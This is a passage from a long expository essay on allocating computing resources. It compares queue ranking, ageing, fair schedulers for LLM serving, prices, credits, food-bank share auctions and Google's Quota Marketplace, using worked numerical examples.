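The usual remedy is *ageing*, which raises a job's rank as it waits. If the allocator adds 0.05 to a job's score for every hour in the queue, the 10-hour job goes from 2 to 3 after 20 hours and then beats any newly arrived 2-hour job. Each short job that waits behind the long one raises the total cost by 20. In return, ageing limits the worst wait, and managers can set its rate according to how much that limit is worth to them.

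Ageing doesn't help if requests permanently exceed supply. The queue then grows without limit, everything in it ages, and the order drifts towards first come, first served. The allocator has to refuse some requests, and an early refusal is better for a team than waiting indefinitely.

Starvation may also follow from the managers' own numbers, as with exploratory research at the AI company. If the managers dislike this, a floor is a better remedy than ageing, because they can see how many hours it guarantees and what they give up to provide them.

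### Urgent work stuck behind routine work

In July 1997, a few days after landing on Mars, NASA's Pathfinder spacecraft began resetting its computer. A low-priority task that gathered weather data had locked a shared resource that a high-priority task, which managed the spacecraft's data bus, also needed. Medium-priority tasks then interrupted the weather task before it could release the lock. The high-priority task had to wait for all of them, and when it missed its deadline, the computer restarted. Engineers reproduced the fault on Earth and sent up a fix called *priority inheritance*. When a higher-priority task is waiting for a locked resource, the task holding the lock takes on that higher priority until it releases the resource.

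This failure is called *priority inversion*, and the AI company could have it too. Suppose a new model can't go to customers until it has passed its safety evaluations. Customer serving ranks first at 10 an hour, but the evaluations rank below the training run, so training in effect goes ahead of the customers who are waiting for the new model. A high-ranked request that is still waiting while lower-ranked ones run is a sign of priority inversion. The allocator can prevent this only if someone has recorded which jobs depend on which.

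Smith's rule can handle such dependencies by treating a chain of jobs as one job. If the evaluations take two hours and have a weight of 1 per hour of waiting, they score 0.5 on their own. If the release that depends on them also takes two hours but has a weight of 30 per hour, the two together score 31/4, or 7.75, and the evaluations move up the queue.

### When everything is urgent

Labels such as "high priority" lose their meaning when people can choose them freely, as researchers at Ai2 could, because "If urgency is free, everyone claims it" (tianpan.co). Once nearly every job has the top label, the queue is first come, first served again, except that anyone who honestly gives a job a lower label goes last. The signs of this problem are a growing share of jobs with the top label and longer waits for those jobs.

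One remedy is to charge more for urgent service, as most large AI providers do. Without charging, a company can assign priority by type of work, as Borg does with separate bands for monitoring, production, batch and best-effort jobs. Teams will then argue that their experiments are production work, but a manager can check that more easily than a claim of urgency. A company can also give each team a fixed number of urgent labels, perhaps five a week. The jobs a team chooses to label will give some indication of which ones matter, though five labels may be far too many for one team and too few for another.

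### Equal shares of a language model

To use these rankings, someone must estimate what each request is worth or how much harm its delay would do. The operator of a language-model server usually has no such estimates for its clients and tries to give them equal shares instead. First come, first served doesn't do this, because the client who sends the most requests gets the most service. Limiting each client's requests per minute protects the others but leaves the server idle when only a few clients are active.

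*Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao et al., 2024) introduced the *Virtual Token Counter* (VTC), the starting point for most later work. VTC tracks how much service each client has received, adding 1 point to the client's count for each token the model reads and 2 for each token it writes, because writing takes more of the server's time. Whenever there is room for another request, the server picks one from the client with the lowest count. A request with 1,000 tokens in and 500 out adds 2,000 points, and one with 200 in and 100 out adds 400, so a client sending the smaller requests has five served for each one from a client sending the larger requests.

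A client who returns after a quiet period would have a low count and could take over the server. VTC prevents this by raising that client's count to the lowest count among clients already in the queue, so nobody can save up unused service. Managers who want unequal shares can divide each client's count by a weight, so that a client with a weight of 2 gets twice as much service as one with a weight of 1.

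Sheng and colleagues proved a limit on how much the service received by two clients can differ while both have requests waiting, however long that lasts. On their main test server, which could hold 10,000 tokens in memory, the limit is 40,000 points. No method that keeps the server busy and never interrupts a request can guarantee a limit below 20,000 points.

Another test replayed real traffic from 27 clients. The measure of unequal service averaged 434 under first come, first served and 252 under VTC, while throughput was almost the same (777 and 779 tokens per second). A limit of five requests per minute lowered the measure to 84 but cut throughput to 340 tokens per second.

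### What later schedulers changed

VTC's turn-taking wastes the cache because the server keeps switching between clients whose requests have nothing in common. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler that gives each client an allowance of service and, among clients with some allowance left, picks the request whose opening text best matches the cache. It processed up to 2.87 times as many tokens per second as VTC. A larger allowance makes more use of the cache but lets clients' shares of service become more unequal.

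Points are also a rough measure of service, because requests with the same number of tokens can differ greatly in how long they take and how much of the GPU they use. In *Equinox*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) keep one count for what the user experiences and another for what the machine does, and rank clients by a weighted sum of the two. They report up to 1.3 times VTC's throughput and up to 60% shorter waits for the first token. The operator has to choose the weights, which amounts to deciding how much its users' time is worth compared with its own costs.

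Giving jobs equal shares at every moment can delay some without speeding up the others. In the Smith's rule example, running the short job first, instead of both at half speed, finishes it two hours sooner without delaying the long one. Yang and colleagues' scheduler, Justitia, applies this idea to AI agents, which often send many requests and need all the answers before they can finish. It works out the order in which agents would finish with equal shares, then gives each in turn as much of the server as it can use. Average completion time was 57.5% lower than with VTC. About 8% of agents finished later than under VTC, by less than 10% on average. The method depends on predicting how much work each agent will need, which is harder for agents that decide what to do as they go.

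Clients can also receive equal totals over an hour and still have very long waits within it. Bali and colleagues put three clients with modest needs on a server with one client that repeatedly requested 6,000-token answers. Their scheduler, FairInference, estimates when each token would have arrived if the client had its own equal share of the server, adds a tolerance, and uses the result as the token's deadline.

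| Scheduler | Modest clients' 99th-percentile wait for the first token | Tokens written per second, all clients |
|---|---:|---:|
| First come, first served | 217 seconds | 1,402 |
| VTC | 92.5 seconds | 1,145 |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 73.7 seconds | 1,197 |
| Fixed slice of memory for each client | 0.9 seconds | 860 |
| FairInference, 1-second tolerance | 1.1 seconds | 975 |
| FairInference, 5-second tolerance | 1.1 seconds | 1,261 |

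With the 5-second tolerance, FairInference did better than VTC on both measures. The test used a small model on one GPU. The guarantee holds only for clients who stay within their share and while prompts arrive below a certain rate.

Duru, a scheduler published by Lee, Hu and colleagues in November 2026, ranks whole agents by how far they have fallen behind. An agent's score is the service it was entitled to divided by the work it has completed, and the agent with the highest score goes first. For example, an agent that has waited or run for an hour while entitled to a quarter of a GPU was due 15 minutes of GPU time. If it has completed ten minutes' worth of work, its score is 1.5. Because the score rises while an agent waits, this is a form of ageing, and it needs no prediction of how much work remains. Even when memory is full, Duru admits a waiting agent once its score reaches 1.

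Across 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware, Duru cut the 99th-percentile slowdown by an average of 44.4%, with throughput between 92% and 127% of an existing agent scheduler's. In one combination the slowdown got worse, because the delay came from long prompts being processed alongside other requests, which reordering the queue can't fix. In a simulated replay of two days of coding-agent traffic, 97.4% of tasks under Duru finished within five times the time they would have taken alone, compared with 93.4% under NVIDIA's Dynamo. Duru used an average of 76 GPUs, and Dynamo used 89.

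All of these schedulers define fairness by how much service clients receive or how long they wait, not by what an answer is worth.

### The price as a cut-off

When the allocator ranks requests by value per hour, the shadow price is the value per hour of the request it is filling when the hours run out. In the AI company's list, the hours run out during the safety evaluations, so the shadow price is 4 an hour. A company can therefore get the same allocation from a ranked list as from a price, as long as jobs can run on any number of hours.

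A program can allocate the hours knowing only the order of the requests, but the managers need the actual values to decide whether to rent more chips. If the hours run out among jobs marked "medium", the managers know which jobs are waiting but not whether those jobs would justify the rent. VTC's counts don't help either, because they measure what clients have already received.

Machine time has a price even in a queue where every job eventually runs and none falls below a cut-off. The price of an hour is the combined hourly waiting cost of all unfinished jobs. In the Smith's rule example, if the machine broke down for an hour before either job started, both would finish an hour later, at a cost of 6 + 20 = 26. Once the short job is done, a lost hour costs 20, and when the queue is empty it costs nothing. With 100 jobs that each cost 5 per hour of waiting, an extra hour of machine time at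 the front of the queue is worth 500. A manager who looks only at the job that runs next could easily miss this.

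## Choosing whether to charge, and in money or credits

An allocator can calculate a price for each request and use it to rank requests without charging anyone. This works if the managers already know what each request is worth. If they don't, charging is a way to find out, because a claimant will usually request only resources it values more than the money or credits it has to give up. How much the managers learn depends on whether they charge in money or credits.

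| Method | What a claimant gives up by asking for an hour | What its request reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Free ranking | Nothing | That it has some use for the hour |
| Fixed quota | Another hour of its own quota | Which of its own jobs it puts first |
| Credits | Other hours it could buy, now or later | How much it wants this hour compared with others |
| Money | Anything else it could buy | How much it wants the hour compared with everything else, given its budget |

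When requests are free, they reveal little about how important each one is, as Ai2 found when its researchers set their own priorities. *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* describes the same problem in systems that divide a computer's time by weights. Users who set their own weights always ask for the highest, and administrators who set the weights for them spend a lot of time doing so and make mistakes.

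Managers can also sort users into classes instead of creating a currency. *Allocation of SUMEX Computer Resources* (Levinthal, 1974), a memo about a shared research computer at Stanford, proposed a few such classes. The top class would hold only projects central to the computer's purpose, and few enough of them to keep the load acceptable. Users don't have to bid, but managers don't learn which of a project's jobs could have waited.

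### What willingness to pay measures

Suppose two people want the same GPU-hour. The first would get 12 units of benefit from it, but she is short of money and would get 4 units from each dollar spent on something else, so she will pay up to $3. The second would get only 2 units from the hour, but he would get half a unit from each dollar spent on something else, so he will pay up to $4. If the hour goes to the higher bidder, he gets it, although she would benefit six times as much.

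Whether this makes prices worse than equal rations depends on how much needs and incomes vary. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity...*, compares the two methods using a simple model in which each person buys:

amount = A − B × λ × p + ε

Here p is the price, and A and B are the same for everyone. The number ε is the person's need, measured by how much more or less they buy than others with the same income. It averages zero. The number λ is how much an extra dollar is worth to them. It averages 1 and is higher for poorer people.

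Ideally, everyone would get the average amount plus their own ε, which is what they would buy if incomes were equal. An equal ration ignores ε, so its average squared error is the variance of need, V[ε]. A market price responds to ε but also to λ, and its average squared error is B²p²V[λ]. Prices therefore get the good to the people who need it better than rations do if:

V[ε] > B² × p² × V[λ]

For example, four teams share 1,000 GPU-hours, with A = 450 and B × p = 200. Two teams have a high need (ε = 100) and two have a low need (ε = −100). In the table, λ is 0.75 or 1.25 when budgets are similar, and 0.25 or 1.75 when they are unequal.

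| Team | Ideal | Equal ration | Price, similar budgets | Price, unequal budgets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| High need, large budget | 350 | 250 | 400 | 500 |
| High need, small budget | 350 | 250 | 300 | 200 |
| Low need, large budget | 150 | 250 | 200 | 300 |
| Low need, small budget | 150 | 250 | 100 | 0 |
| Average squared error | 0 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 22,500 |

The price does much better than the ration when teams have similar budgets. It does worse when budgets are unequal, and a well-funded team with a low need gets more hours than a poorly funded team with a high need.

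Managers can't observe λ, but they can tell from what people buy whether the condition holds. If need and income are unrelated, prices do better than rationing when more than half of the variation in purchases remains among people with the same income. A worse shortage strengthens the case for rationing, because it raises the clearing price and so makes differences in income matter more.

Weitzman's 1974 working paper of the same title measured the benefit to consumers instead of the squared error and arrived at the same condition, so the result isn't peculiar to squared error. A more serious limitation is that the model leaves out the money the seller collects. Weitzman warns that this might be the most important consideration, since the money could go to flood victims or to an oil billionaire. The model also measures need by purchases, so a safety team that doesn't realize it should run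 more tests has a low ε, however much the company needs those tests.

### Charging less than the market price

Managers can choose an option between a full market price and equal rations. In *Redistributive Allocation Mechanisms*, Akbarpour, Dworczak and Kominers (2023) work out when a planner who cares about distribution should charge less than the clearing price and ration the resource. In their model, the planner would like to favour the people for whom a dollar does the most good, but she can't identify them by asking because everyone would claim to be one of them. She has to infer who they are from how much each person is willing to pay and from a *label*, which is a characteristic she can verify, such as income or student status.

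Knowing only that someone is a student can justify a discount. Suppose a dollar given to an average student counts for more than a dollar of revenue, the planner can't simply give students cash, and every student has some use for the good. The planner should then offer the lowest-quality version free to the students who would pay least, and ration it by lottery or some other method. She can charge the other students below-market prices for better versions.

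Making everything free for the whole group needs a stronger reason. Suppose the students' values for the best version are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a dollar benefits each student equally. Making everything free is best only if the planner values a dollar for a student at least twice as much as a dollar of revenue. If the students' values run only from 8 to 10, the planner needs to value it only about 1.1 times as much, because a lottery does little harm when everyone wants the good about equally. If the planner can pay the group in cash, making everything free is never best.

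A low willingness to pay can also be a sign of hardship. If one person would pay $500,000 for a house and another $50,000, the second is probably poorer. But if one would pay $10 for a cinema ticket and the other $1, the second probably just isn't interested in the film. When the sign is strong, as with the house, the planner should offer a choice between a high price with certainty and a low price with rationing. People who can pay the high price then choose to, and nobody has to prove they are poor. Suppose users can get a slot on a computer for certain at 10 units, or have a 50% chance of getting it at 1 unit, paid only if they get it. Someone who values the slot at 30 gains 20 by paying the full price and 14.5 on average from the cheaper option, so he pays the full price. Someone who values it at 8 takes the chance.

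In *Redistribution Through Markets*, Dworczak, Kominers and Akbarpour (2021) reach a similar result for markets with both buyers and sellers, where price controls can be worthwhile if there is enough inequality among the buyers or among the sellers. But Akbarpour and colleagues expect market prices to be best in many and perhaps most settings, including when the claimants are companies or the revenue can do a lot of good elsewhere. A publicly funded computing centre might reasonably charge companies the full price and ration cheap hours among students, particularly if it cannot award grants.

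### Paying to skip the wait

AI providers already sell fast and slow access at different prices. Zhu (2026), in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, compares the prices of service tiers listed on 31 October 2026 by one large model router, a service that passes requests to many providers.

| Tier | Service | Median price relative to standard |
|---|---|---:|
| Batch | Completed within a day | 0.50 |
| Flex | May be slower, or unavailable at busy times | 0.50 |
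| Priority | Faster or more reliable than standard | 2.00 |

Providers discount work that can wait because they buy enough chips for their busiest hour, and this work fills some of the idle time in other hours. On one public marketplace, traffic in the busiest hour of the day is 2.6 times that in the quietest, so chips bought for that peak would be 69% busy on average. Answering quickly also takes more capacity per token, because a chip produces more tokens in total when it handles many requests together, though each request then takes longer.

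Providers set these ratios as round numbers by policy and keep them the same whether the chips are busy or idle. When too many people want the cheaper service, providers limit it with usage caps and queues. In Zhu's model, the most profitable price for deferrable work is halfway between the standard price and what the capacity is worth in its next-best use. If the standard price is $10 and spare capacity is worth almost nothing, the best price is about $5, as in the table. If other customers would make that capacity worth $6, the best price is $8. A fixed half-price discount is therefore about right when chips are idle but too large when they are busy, at least for a provider trying to maximize profit.

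The tiers resemble the choice between certainty and a low price in the theory of Akbarpour and colleagues, though providers introduced them to sell idle capacity. A customer who pays $20 for priority service instead of $10 reveals that speed is worth at least $10 to them. Choosing the $5 batch service reveals much less, because an insurer that doesn't need its documents until morning and a student who needs an answer now but can't afford faster service will both choose it. An allocator that treats every batch request as unimportant will underestimate the student's need.

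### Credits instead of money

Issuing credits lets managers decide how much each claimant can spend. In 1968, the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland described an auction of computer time in which the price moved with demand, while managers set users' relative priority so that more important projects got better access. The auction also avoided the swings in use within the month that often come with monthly budgets. According to Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, such projects appear every few years, but the approach had not caught on in practice by 2005.

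One reason may be that, in the simplest cases, credits don't direct resources to the claimants who value them most. Suppose the AI company with 1,000 GPU-hours gives its four claimants 250 credits each, and unspent credits become worthless at the end of the day. Customer serving, the training run and exploratory research each spend all their credits, while the safety team buys its full 200 hours. The price settles at about 0.94 credits per hour, the other three get 267 hours each, and the total value is about 5,870, compared with 7,400 for the best allocation. The claimants' values of 10, 6, 4 and 3 per hour have no effect because nobody has anything else to spend credits on.

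The managers could get the best allocation by issuing 400 credits to customer serving, 500 to training, 100 to safety and none to research, but only if they already knew what that allocation was, in which case they could just as well hand out the hours directly. Managers learn something new from credits only when claimants can choose between different things, such as today's hours and next week's, or newer and older chips.

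Google Brain's credits gave researchers that kind of choice. Anna Goldie remembers that researchers also pooled their credits, which widened the choice. Pooling put idle credits to use and let a group do what no member had enough credits to do alone. Goldie told the Los Angeles Times that it was a powerful way for people to "bond together and make something happen".

When credits are spread across many researchers, it is hard to pool enough for a very large job. If 100 researchers have 10 credits each and an hour costs 1 credit, a training run that needs 500 hours takes the entire budgets of 50 people. David Luan, who later founded the AI startup Adept, has said that Google Brain's credit market made it hard to gather enough compute for large projects, according to Summify's summary of a podcast interview. The fault lies more in how Google spread its credits than in credits themselves, since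 managers can issue credits directly to a project. In the example, though, they would have to decide that the training run deserved half the compute, and giving every researcher a budget is appealing largely because it avoids such decisions.

DeepMind, the lab that Google merged with Brain, had a more top-down structure. Google still sets aside some compute for individual researchers, though less while large models are training. It also now has another credit market for training chips. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, says some researchers at top labs work on language models because they won't get any chips otherwise. If they had credits, they could spend them on an unpopular idea instead.

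### Food banks that bid

The best evidence about credits comes from the allocation of donated food. Feeding America, a charity that passes donated food to more than 200 regional food banks, used to offer each truckload to the food bank at the head of a queue. A food bank moved up the queue if it had received little food relative to the number of poor people in its area. The food bank offered a load had four to six hours to accept or decline it, and a declined load still counted as food received.

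The queue gave each area about the same number of pounds of food per poor person, as Feeding America intended. But the charity supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' stock and knew little about the rest. Prendergast (2017) recalls in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* that the charity offered potatoes to Idaho's food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them.

In 2005 the charity replaced the queue with auctions, which Prendergast helped to design. Food banks bid in "shares", a currency they can spend only on this food. The designers rejected real money because food banks in rich areas raise more of it. Each food bank instead gets shares in proportion to the need in its area, and every night the system uses the same formula to redistribute the shares spent that day.

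Other rules protect small food banks. Bids are sealed, and the charity lists the food at least two hours before bidding closes, so a large food bank gains nothing by having someone watch the auction to the end. Small food banks can borrow shares without interest or split a truckload with others. Bids can also be negative, down to −2,000 shares, so a food bank can earn shares by taking food that nobody wants.

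John Arnold, one of the designers, ran a food bank in Michigan and told Prendergast at the start, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." He didn't believe in markets, but he became one of the system's most enthusiastic users.

The auctions showed how differently food banks valued things that the queue had treated as equal. A pound of cereal sold for as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, mostly because food banks already got so much produce from elsewhere. Food banks with plenty of basic food bought smaller amounts of cereal and pasta, or saved their shares, which left more for the others. Food banks that bought mainly cheap food got 66% more of it than the queue would have given them, and 10% more of the expensive kind.

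*The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast 2022) estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year. Small food banks got 72% more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Donations also rose by more than 100 million pounds, but this is weaker evidence for the auctions, since a charity's donations can grow for many reasons.

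Prendergast helped design the system he evaluated, so a separate estimate is useful. In *Choice by Design*, Altmann used individual food banks' bids from 2014 to 2017 to model what they needed, then simulated the old queue. Altmann estimated that the change to auctions was worth as much to food banks as receiving 32.7% more food, and that about 88% of them were better off. Altmann also simulated auctions that sold one truckload at a time. Letting food banks show how much they wanted each load accounted for 36% of the gain. Offering the day's loads together, so that food banks could compare them before bidding, accounted for 48%. A compute allocator may therefore get some of the benefit of a market by listing all its free hours before anyone chooses, without a more sophisticated way of charging.

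Shares measure need only as well as the rule used to allocate them. Marketplace's *How Feeding America's "Choice System" facilitates equitable food distribution* (2025) reports on bidding in November 2025, when a government shutdown had disrupted programmes supplying baby formula. A food bank in Missouri won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but lost a truckload of baby formula to a food bank in New York, which bid 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri food bank had. The price doesn't show which area had the worse shortage, because a food bank with more poor people in its area has more shares and can outbid a smaller one for any single truckload, even if the smaller one's clients are in greater need.

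Prendergast thinks credits worked here partly because more than a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that loses today can bid again tomorrow. The food banks also expect to be bidding for years, which makes shares worth saving. Small research jobs meet these conditions fairly well, but a team with one experiment to finish before its funding ends has no reason to save its credits and will spend them all whatever the price.

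In either setting, managers can't tell from credit prices alone whether to rent more capacity. A GPU-hour that sells for 5 credits is worth more to its buyer than one that sells for 1, but to decide whether to rent another hour for $4, managers need to know what the work is worth in money.

### Equal budgets for AI agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their AI agents would use to bid for shared resources such as compute, data and places at the front of a queue. The idea builds on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed an auction with equal budgets as a model of fair division. The result should pass his *envy test*, meaning that no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

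Equal budgets deal with the problem in Weitzman's model because nobody gets more hours by being richer, but only while people can't buy credits. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that credits might be exchangeable for ordinary money, with regulation to protect their purpose. If a rich user buys credits from a poor one, both consider themselves better off, but the compute goes to the rich user. Weitzman made the same point about people selling their ration tickets.

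Tomašev and colleagues also raise the objection that more capable agents may gain more from equal credits, because they bid better or get more out of what they buy. The envy test detects only the advantage from better bidding. Suppose two users have 100 credits each and work that could run at any time. The first user's agent waits for a quiet hour and buys 100 GPU-hours at 1 credit each. The second user's agent buys during a rush at 2 credits each and gets 50. The second user would prefer the first user's hours, so the allocation fails the test. If both agents instead buy 100 hours at the same price, the allocation passes because their purchases are identical, even if the first agent completes 20 tasks with those hours and the second only 10.

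A market can reduce the advantage that users with better agents have in bidding by charging everyone the same price in each round, publishing past prices and offering a competent bidding agent to anyone who wants one. Feeding America made a similar offer to bid on behalf of its food banks, but they used it only when a director was on holiday. The advantage these users have in making use of their compute hours is harder to remove. Giving extra credits to users with weaker agents would move compute to where it produces less, and would reward people for using a worse agent. If the difference comes from access to better models, giving everyone access to a good one may be simpler.

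Equal budgets also leave out people who have no agent or don't want one in the market. Tomašev and colleagues accept that these people's interests need some other protection. Anyone affected by what the agents do with the compute also needs such protection.

The paper also proposes "mission economies", markets that would direct large amounts of compute to problems society considers urgent. This conflicts with equal budgets, because agents spending their users' credits will serve their users' purposes. If 1,000 users have 1 credit each, a government that wants half the compute to go to vaccine research has to issue another 1,000 credits to vaccine researchers. Someone still has to decide how much compute the mission should get, just as Feeding America had to decide what counts as need.

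A budget of credits also doesn't guarantee a fixed number of hours. Suppose the AI company's teams normally spend 1,000 credits a day on 1,000 GPU-hours, and the safety team's 200 credits buy the 200 hours it needs. Shortly before a release, the other teams spend an extra 1,000 credits they have saved. The price doubles, and the safety team can buy only 100 hours, just when the company most needs the team's tests. To prevent this, managers can increase the team's credits whenever the price rises, or give it the 200 hours and let the other teams bid for the remaining 800.

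## Running a market whose prices follow demand

Google allocates several hundred thousand training chips through Quota Marketplace, a credit-based market that thousands of people use every day. Sivan and colleagues, who built it, know of no earlier market for computing resources on this scale.

### From company priorities to bids

Google's priorities enter the market in two stages. Company administrators give each business unit a *market weight*, which fixes the unit's total purchasing power. The unit then issues its own credits and pays them to its teams as a regular income. If a unit has weight W and issues C credits an hour, the market values them at:

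value of one credit = W / C

Suppose a unit with a weight of 1,000 issues 1,000 credits an hour, and its safety team gets 100 of them. If the unit's administrators issue another 1,000 credits to other teams, every credit loses half its value, so the unit as a whole gains nothing and the safety team can buy only half as much at the same market price.

Sivan and colleagues count it as an advantage that credits aren't zero-sum, because an administrator can raise one team's income without choosing another team to cut. This avoids an argument, but chips are still zero-sum, so other teams lose chips through the market, and nobody has to look at which teams those are.

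Business units at Google pay for their market weight with dollars they could have spent on staff or other equipment. Their credits therefore have a rough money value, unlike the shares that food banks bid with.

Engineers can put jobs in their team's queue and leave the bidding to an automated program. It works down the queue, estimates what each job will cost, and uses the team's balance and income to set a bid for each type of chip. So each team ranks its own jobs and competes with other teams through market prices. An engineer can set the highest price to pay for a job, and a team can limit its bids to some multiple of its income. Most users keep the default settings unless prices are swinging a lot.

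### Clearing the market

For each type of chip, the market looks for a price at which the teams' allocations add up to the supply. Each team gets whichever is smaller, the amount it needs or the amount its bid can buy:

allocation = the smaller of demand and (bid / price)

Suppose the AI company with 1,000 GPU-hours runs such a market, and its four claimants bid 4,000, 2,000, 500 and 500 credits. The price settles at 5.

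| | Demand | Bid | Hours at a price of 5 | Hours if safety bids 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Customer serving | 400 | 4,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Training run | 500 | 2,000 | 400 | 343 |
| Safety evaluations | 200 | 500 | 100 | 171 |
| Exploratory research | 300 | 500 | 100 | 86 |
| Price per hour | | | 5.00 | 5.83 |

The customer serving team could afford 800 hours but needs only 400, so it pays 2,000 credits and keeps the rest of its bid. Raising its bid to 10,000 credits would not change the result. The other three teams spend their whole bids and split the remaining 600 hours in proportion to what they bid.

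By the managers' values, this allocation is worth 7,100, which is 300 less than the best one, because 100 hours moved from the training run, where they are worth 6 each, to exploratory research, where they are worth 3. The price is correct in that it clears the market, but the bids reflect a different objective from the managers' table. Some managers might prefer this result because research now gets some hours.

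If the managers double the safety team's credits, its larger bid raises the price to 5.83, and the team gets 171 hours instead of 200. To get 200 hours, it would need 1,250 credits, at a price of 6.25, and more if the training team raised its bid in response. The extra 71 hours come mostly from the training run, and customer serving pays 333 credits more for the same 400 hours.

Some units at Google also own chips from before the market existed, and their teams pay a blended price. If a unit owns 300 chips of some type and buys another 100 at a market price of 8, it charges its teams 2 for each of the 400. A team there may run a job worth 3 per chip, while a team in a unit with no chips of its own would have to pay 8 and so forgoes a job worth 7 per chip. The blended price accommodates the earlier ownership, and a company starting from scratch could avoid it.

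### What changed at Google

Sivan and colleagues compare two pools, each with hundreds of thousands of chips of the same popular type. In the market pool, jobs occupied an average of 93% of the chips. In the conventional pool, where administrators assign chips to teams for months at a time, the average was 75%.

The difference in *opportunistic* use was larger, at 5.67% in the market pool and 33.5% in the conventional one. Opportunistic jobs run on chips that no prioritised job has claimed, so which ones run is close to random from the company's point of view. If these percentages are shares of all the chips, prioritised jobs occupied about 87% of the market pool and 41.5% of the conventional pool.

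Teams also found new chips faster. When Google added chips to a market pool and a conventional pool at the same time, occupancy in the market pool rose almost as fast as supply, without any announcement, while occupancy in the conventional pool lagged well behind. Google also introduced a new type of chip that teams had to adapt their work to use. Its price started very low, but as teams told each other about the bargain, it quickly rose nearly to the price of the older type the chip could replace.

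Google can take chips back from the market within minutes, so it also lends the market chips that are held in reserve for surges in customer traffic, or that arrived before the unit that ordered them is due to start paying. Over ten weeks, these loans always added at least about 25% to the market's capacity.

The market loses some of these gains because it treats chips as more interchangeable than they are. In about 10% of cases, a team wins enough chips, but other jobs are competing for the ones at the location where its job has to run. In about 1% of cases, the chips are in the right place but in the wrong arrangement. A job for 64 chips may need a 4×4×4 block spread over 16 connected machines, and the scheduler has to interrupt other jobs to clear one. Delay between submitting a job and starting it wasted another 1.3% of occupancy. Engineers have since cut the typical market cycle from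 100 seconds to under 30, which recovered some of that loss.

The figures are impressive, but they come from the people who built the system, and Google didn't assign teams to the two pools at random. The market suits jobs that can tolerate interruption, and such jobs may be easier to fit into gaps under any system. More importantly, occupancy doesn't measure the value of the work, because a chip counts as occupied whether its job trains a useful model or repeats a failed experiment. A job counts as prioritised because a team had credits for it, so the figures show that the chips follow Google's weights much more closely than before, but not whether those weights are right.

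### Karma, where every hour costs one credit

Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023), in *Karma*, propose a simpler credit system for users whose needs change over time. In records from Google and the database company Snowflake, the standard deviation of demand was at least half the average for between 40% and 70% of users. Applying max-min fairness separately in each period treats such users badly. In one example, three users with the same average demand share six units in each of five periods, and one receives ten units in total while another receives five.

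Karma keeps a record of past use. Each user has a fair share, and managers can guarantee any fraction of it in every period. The user gets free credits for the part that isn't guaranteed, and earns a credit whenever someone else borrows one of its unused guaranteed units. Borrowing a unit always costs one credit, and when too many users want to borrow, the one with the most credits goes first.

Suppose two teams share 1,000 GPU-hours a day, and neither has a guaranteed share. On Monday the first team uses 300 hours and the second uses 700, which leaves the first team 400 credits ahead. On Tuesday both want 700. Karma gives the first team 400 hours, which makes their credits equal, then splits the other 600 evenly. The first team gets 700 hours and the second 300, so each has had 1,000 over the two days. With max-min fairness applied each day, the first team would have had 800 and the second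 1,200.

On real workloads, Vuppalapati and colleagues found that Karma matched the average performance of max-min fairness while cutting the differences between users by a factor of up to about 2.4. A user can't get more by exaggerating its needs. It could gain a little by understating them, but only if it knew everyone else's future demand, and it could lose far more if it guessed wrong.

Karma is limited because a credit buys the same amount every day, however much a team needs the chips that day. Sivan and colleagues illustrate this with two teams that share two chips for two days. Say the first team gets a value of 1 from each chip on Monday and 0.1 on Tuesday, and the second team's values are reversed. Both ask for both chips on both days. Because their requests are identical, Karma gives each team one chip a day, for a total value of 1.1 each. In a market, each team would spend all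 its credits on its good day and get both chips, for a value of 2.

Teams could try to fix this by not asking for chips on days when they matter less, but that can leave chips idle. Suppose the first team's work is worth 0.4 per chip on Monday and 1 on Tuesday, and the second team needs chips only on Tuesday. If the first team takes chips on Monday, it falls behind in the queue for Tuesday, so it asks for none on Monday and the chips sit idle. A low price on Monday would let the team use them without losing its place in Tuesday's queue.

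A fixed price also disadvantages teams with short bursts of work. Suppose four teams share four chips for four days, and one team needs all four chips on the first day and none afterwards. Karma gives it one chip that day, which is a quarter of its fair share over the four days. In a market, the team can spend its whole budget on the first day, and the others do better by waiting. Karma can't allocate the chips this way because it has no information about the team's future needs, whereas the team does.

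### What the efficiency proof assumes

Sivan and colleagues prove that a simplified version of their market is Pareto efficient over time. Suppose another allocation were better for one team and no worse for the rest. At the market's prices, that team's share must cost more than it spent, or the team would have bought it. The other teams' shares must cost at least as much as they spent, so the new allocation must cost more in total than the original. But both allocations use the same chips on the same days, so their total costs must be equal, which is a contradiction.

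The proof assumes that no team is large enough to move prices, and that teams know their future needs and future prices well enough to spend their credits optimally. It also assumes that teams always want more chips than there are, that they can use any fraction of what they request, that all chips are of one type, and that none belong to particular units.

The first assumption fails at a company where one training run needs half the chips, and the assumption about fractions fails for indivisible jobs. The assumption about foresight is hard for anyone to meet, because a safety team deciding how much to spend in March has to guess whether a release in April will double the price. Where the proof does apply, the market would be Pareto efficient even if the safety team had almost no income.

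A second result limits how unfair the market can be. If a team's average price per chip is 25% above the overall average, it still gets at least 1/1.25, or 80%, of its fair share. At Google, prices vary a lot over time, but the average price each team pays varies less, according to Sivan and colleagues. That makes sense when teams' needs are unrelated. But a safety team that runs most of its tests just before releases, when everyone else is busy too, would pay more than average.

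### Setting a price without knowing what comes next

An allocator often has to answer a request before it sees the later ones. Balseiro, Lu and Mirrokni (2020), in *The Best of Many Worlds*, study a rule that needs no forecast. (Mirrokni is also one of the designers of Quota Marketplace.) The allocator has a fixed budget for the whole period and divides it into equal targets. It accepts a request if its value is above the current price of the resources it would use, then updates the price. In the simplest version:

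new price = old price + k × (amount used − target)

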